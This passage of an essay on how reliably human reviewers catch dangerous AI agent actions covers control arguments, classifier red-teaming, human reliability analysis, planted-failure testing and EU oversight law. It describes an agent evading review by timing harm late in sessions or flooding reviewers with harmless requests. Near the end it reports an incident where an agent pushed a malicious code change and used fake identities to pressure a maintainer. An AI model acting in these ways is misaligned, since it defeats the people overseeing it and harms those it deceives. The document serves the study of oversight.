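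The hardest agent to guard against is one that chooses when to cause harm. An average catch rate describes only failures that happen at random times. Control arguments, as Clymer and colleagues set them out, assume that at least some models will pursue their best available strategy for causing harm, so the rate that matters is the overseer's lowest. Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands late in a session, so a harmful agent that waited until then would succeed about 95% of the time. It could also choose actions that don't look dangerous in the prompt, or flood the overseer with harmless requests beforehand.

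Developers have begun to test monitoring software against deliberate attempts to evade it. Apollo Research, a safety company, designed attacks for Anthropic to find weaknesses in the auto mode classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, know of no comparable public test of the human reviewers who come after such monitors. Until there is one, a developer has little basis for claiming a particular catch rate against an agent that is trying to get past those reviewers. The safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* avoids this problem by never assuming that a reviewer can outsmart the agent.

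### Human error in nuclear power and aviation

Other industries have spent decades estimating how reliably people intervene, a practice nuclear engineers call human reliability analysis. Its best-known method, THERP, comes from a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983. An analyst divides an operator's task into steps, gives each step a probability of error, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress, training and the layout of the controls. In the handbook's standard estimates, a control-room crew's chance of having failed to diagnose an abnormal event falls from about 10% after ten minutes to 1% after 20 minutes and 0.1% after 30.

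THERP also does not treat checks as independent. It defines five levels of dependence, from none to complete. At the "high" level, a second check that normally misses a share N of errors misses (1 + N)/2 of those the first check missed. Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands overall, so high dependence predicts that they would miss 93% of the ones the classifier missed. They missed 95%. The formula was not meant for a person and a classifier, but its prediction is much closer than the 86.4% expected under independence.

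Overseers of AI agents can't use the nuclear probabilities, which rest heavily on expert judgement and describe trained crews following written procedures for known emergencies. There is no such list of emergencies for agents, and the way they fail can change every few months with a new model. The nuclear analysts' practices are more transferable than their numbers. They estimate the probability that the person will fail, give reasons for the estimate, and account explicitly for time and dependence.

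An experiment that shows an overseer one clearly dangerous command, with nothing else going wrong, could be too easy, as Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX were. Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to counter any unwanted nose-down command from the aircraft's MCAS software. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested pilots' responses without reproducing the kind of sensor fault involved. In the real flights, that fault also set off several other alerts, so the crews faced a far more confusing problem than the pilots in the tests had.

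### Planting failures in real work

Airport security comes closest to what a developer would need. Threat image projection inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage, so supervisors can measure each screener's catch rate during ordinary shifts. Many countries require it. In the EU, screeners whose rate falls below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. EU rules also limit screening to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over longer periods.

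Screeners' performance on planted images seems to predict their performance on real objects. In *Reliability and Validity of Threat Image Projection Data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) compared screeners' results on these images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests. But measuring an individual screener with acceptable reliability took about 100 planted images, and the images had to be hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them.

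Realism is hard to achieve even for X-ray images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a representative sample of images and found visible artefacts in 24% and unrealistic scenarios in 26%. A screener who learns to spot the artefacts will score well without getting better at finding bombs.

In August 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), proposed something similar for AI agents. It recommends inserting synthetic failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses into the stream of requests that people approve, and measuring how many they catch. Reviewers would also judge cases from past work, which have no planted answer, first with plenty of time and then under a normal workload. The gap between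 the two sets of judgements would show how much the workload impairs their judgement. The organisation could use the result to limit how many requests each reviewer handles. Beyond that limit, it would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

What a test of oversight measures depends on where the flaws are planted. Inserting a bad action into the approval queue tests only whether the reviewer recognises it. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, across all of an agent's activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. This also tests whether reviewers get to see the flaws, and it accounts for overlap in what the layers miss, which multiplying their separate miss rates would not. Medical laboratories in the United States already follow a comparable rule and must process samples with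 known but undisclosed contents alongside patients' samples.

The test must not itself do harm, so Anthropic changed only the text on the screen. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against letting a failed test alter a live system, and recommends tracing the proposed action from the approval request to its effects. A refusal should block every route to the action, and a modified action should need new approval. The author's own approval queue failed such an audit, even though it was meant to reserve decisions for people. If the approval prompt is not connected to the action, the overseer's catch rate is zero even when they answer correctly, because a refusal stops nothing.

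Measuring one person's error rate with planted failures takes a long time. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day and meets one planted failure in every 200 would need 200 working days to face 100 of them, and by then the agent would probably have changed. A company can measure its staff as a group much sooner, but it may not learn which individuals are careless. Planting also makes failures more common, which should itself improve detection, so the measured rate applies only while the planting continues.

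A cheaper check is available to any company that knows roughly how often its agent fails. Since every catch is an interruption,

catch rate ≤ share of actions interrupted / base rate

If 1% of actions are harmful and a reviewer refuses 0.3% of all actions, the reviewer catches at most 30% of the harmful ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers the extreme case and concludes that someone who never overrules a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. Comparing the refusal rate with the rate of harmful actions can reveal a bad reviewer, but a high enough refusal rate doesn't show that a reviewer is good, because the refusals may all be false stops.

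### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't ask for a catch rate. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, lists what the overseer must be in a position to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation
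- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

The requirement of a safe state matters for agents because stopping one halfway through a task can do damage. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the article as requiring a person who can override the system, not merely one who is present. Even on that reading, a provider could meet the listed conditions with an overseer who has every means of stopping harmful actions but still approves most of them. Meeting those legal conditions is therefore not enough for a safety case, which depends on what the overseer will actually do.

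Awareness of over-reliance is the weakest of the listed protections. In the road-hazard experiments described earlier, telling people that they tend to miss rare hazards didn't significantly help. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that awareness is difficult to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on the companies that provide AI, doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of over-reliance. Article 14 goes further for some uses of remote biometric identification by requiring two competent people to verify each match separately. If each person independently caught 60% of false matches, together they would catch 84%. But a match that fools one person is more likely to fool the other, as with the testers and the classifier.

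These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days before then an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. The delay was partly because European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an updated briefing, notes that they had published one by October 2026, on quality management. The remaining standards could require planted-failure tests, which would give "effectively" a measurable meaning.

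There is reason to doubt rules that require human oversight without defining it. In 2022, Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers, and concluded that people generally can't perform the functions the policies assign to them.

### The case for human overseers

The low catch rates come mostly from people who had many trivial decisions to make and little reason to care about them. Developers need not use people that way. Turan contrasts an automated guard that sends its reviewer five actions a day, few enough to read carefully, with one that sends five hundred. Reid and colleagues suggest letting software handle low-risk, reversible actions and leaving irreversible, unusual or far-reaching ones to people. Despite its testers' results, Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

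Human reviewers also contribute things that a catch rate doesn't measure. A company can hold a reviewer responsible for a decision, and the reviewer can refuse to go along with colleagues or question whether the task should happen at all. But holding reviewers responsible is fair only if they have real power over the outcome. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally in charge but can't in practice judge independently. It proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers should not benefit when the agent's work is approved.

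Under good conditions, a person can refuse to approve an agent's harmful action, as an incident in July 2026 shows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could attack a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to approve it.

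According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), a 24-year-old student, Sinan Can Demir, noticed the malicious code and warned the maintainer. Two accounts controlled by the agent argued with Demir, who didn't know they were AI and began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that he had been right.

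The people in this case had several advantages. The change could not affect the project until the maintainer accepted it, so there was no deadline. Demir could examine the code instead of relying on the agent's description, and he could test his suspicion safely. He and the maintainer were independent of the organisation running the agent and had nothing to gain from approving its work. Few developers who answer a hundred prompts a day have any of these advantages.

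Catching one attack out of one shows only that the catch rate is above 5%, with 95% confidence. It may not show even that, because attacks that succeed unnoticed are never recorded. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. It is now adding tighter controls on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent's actions in real time.
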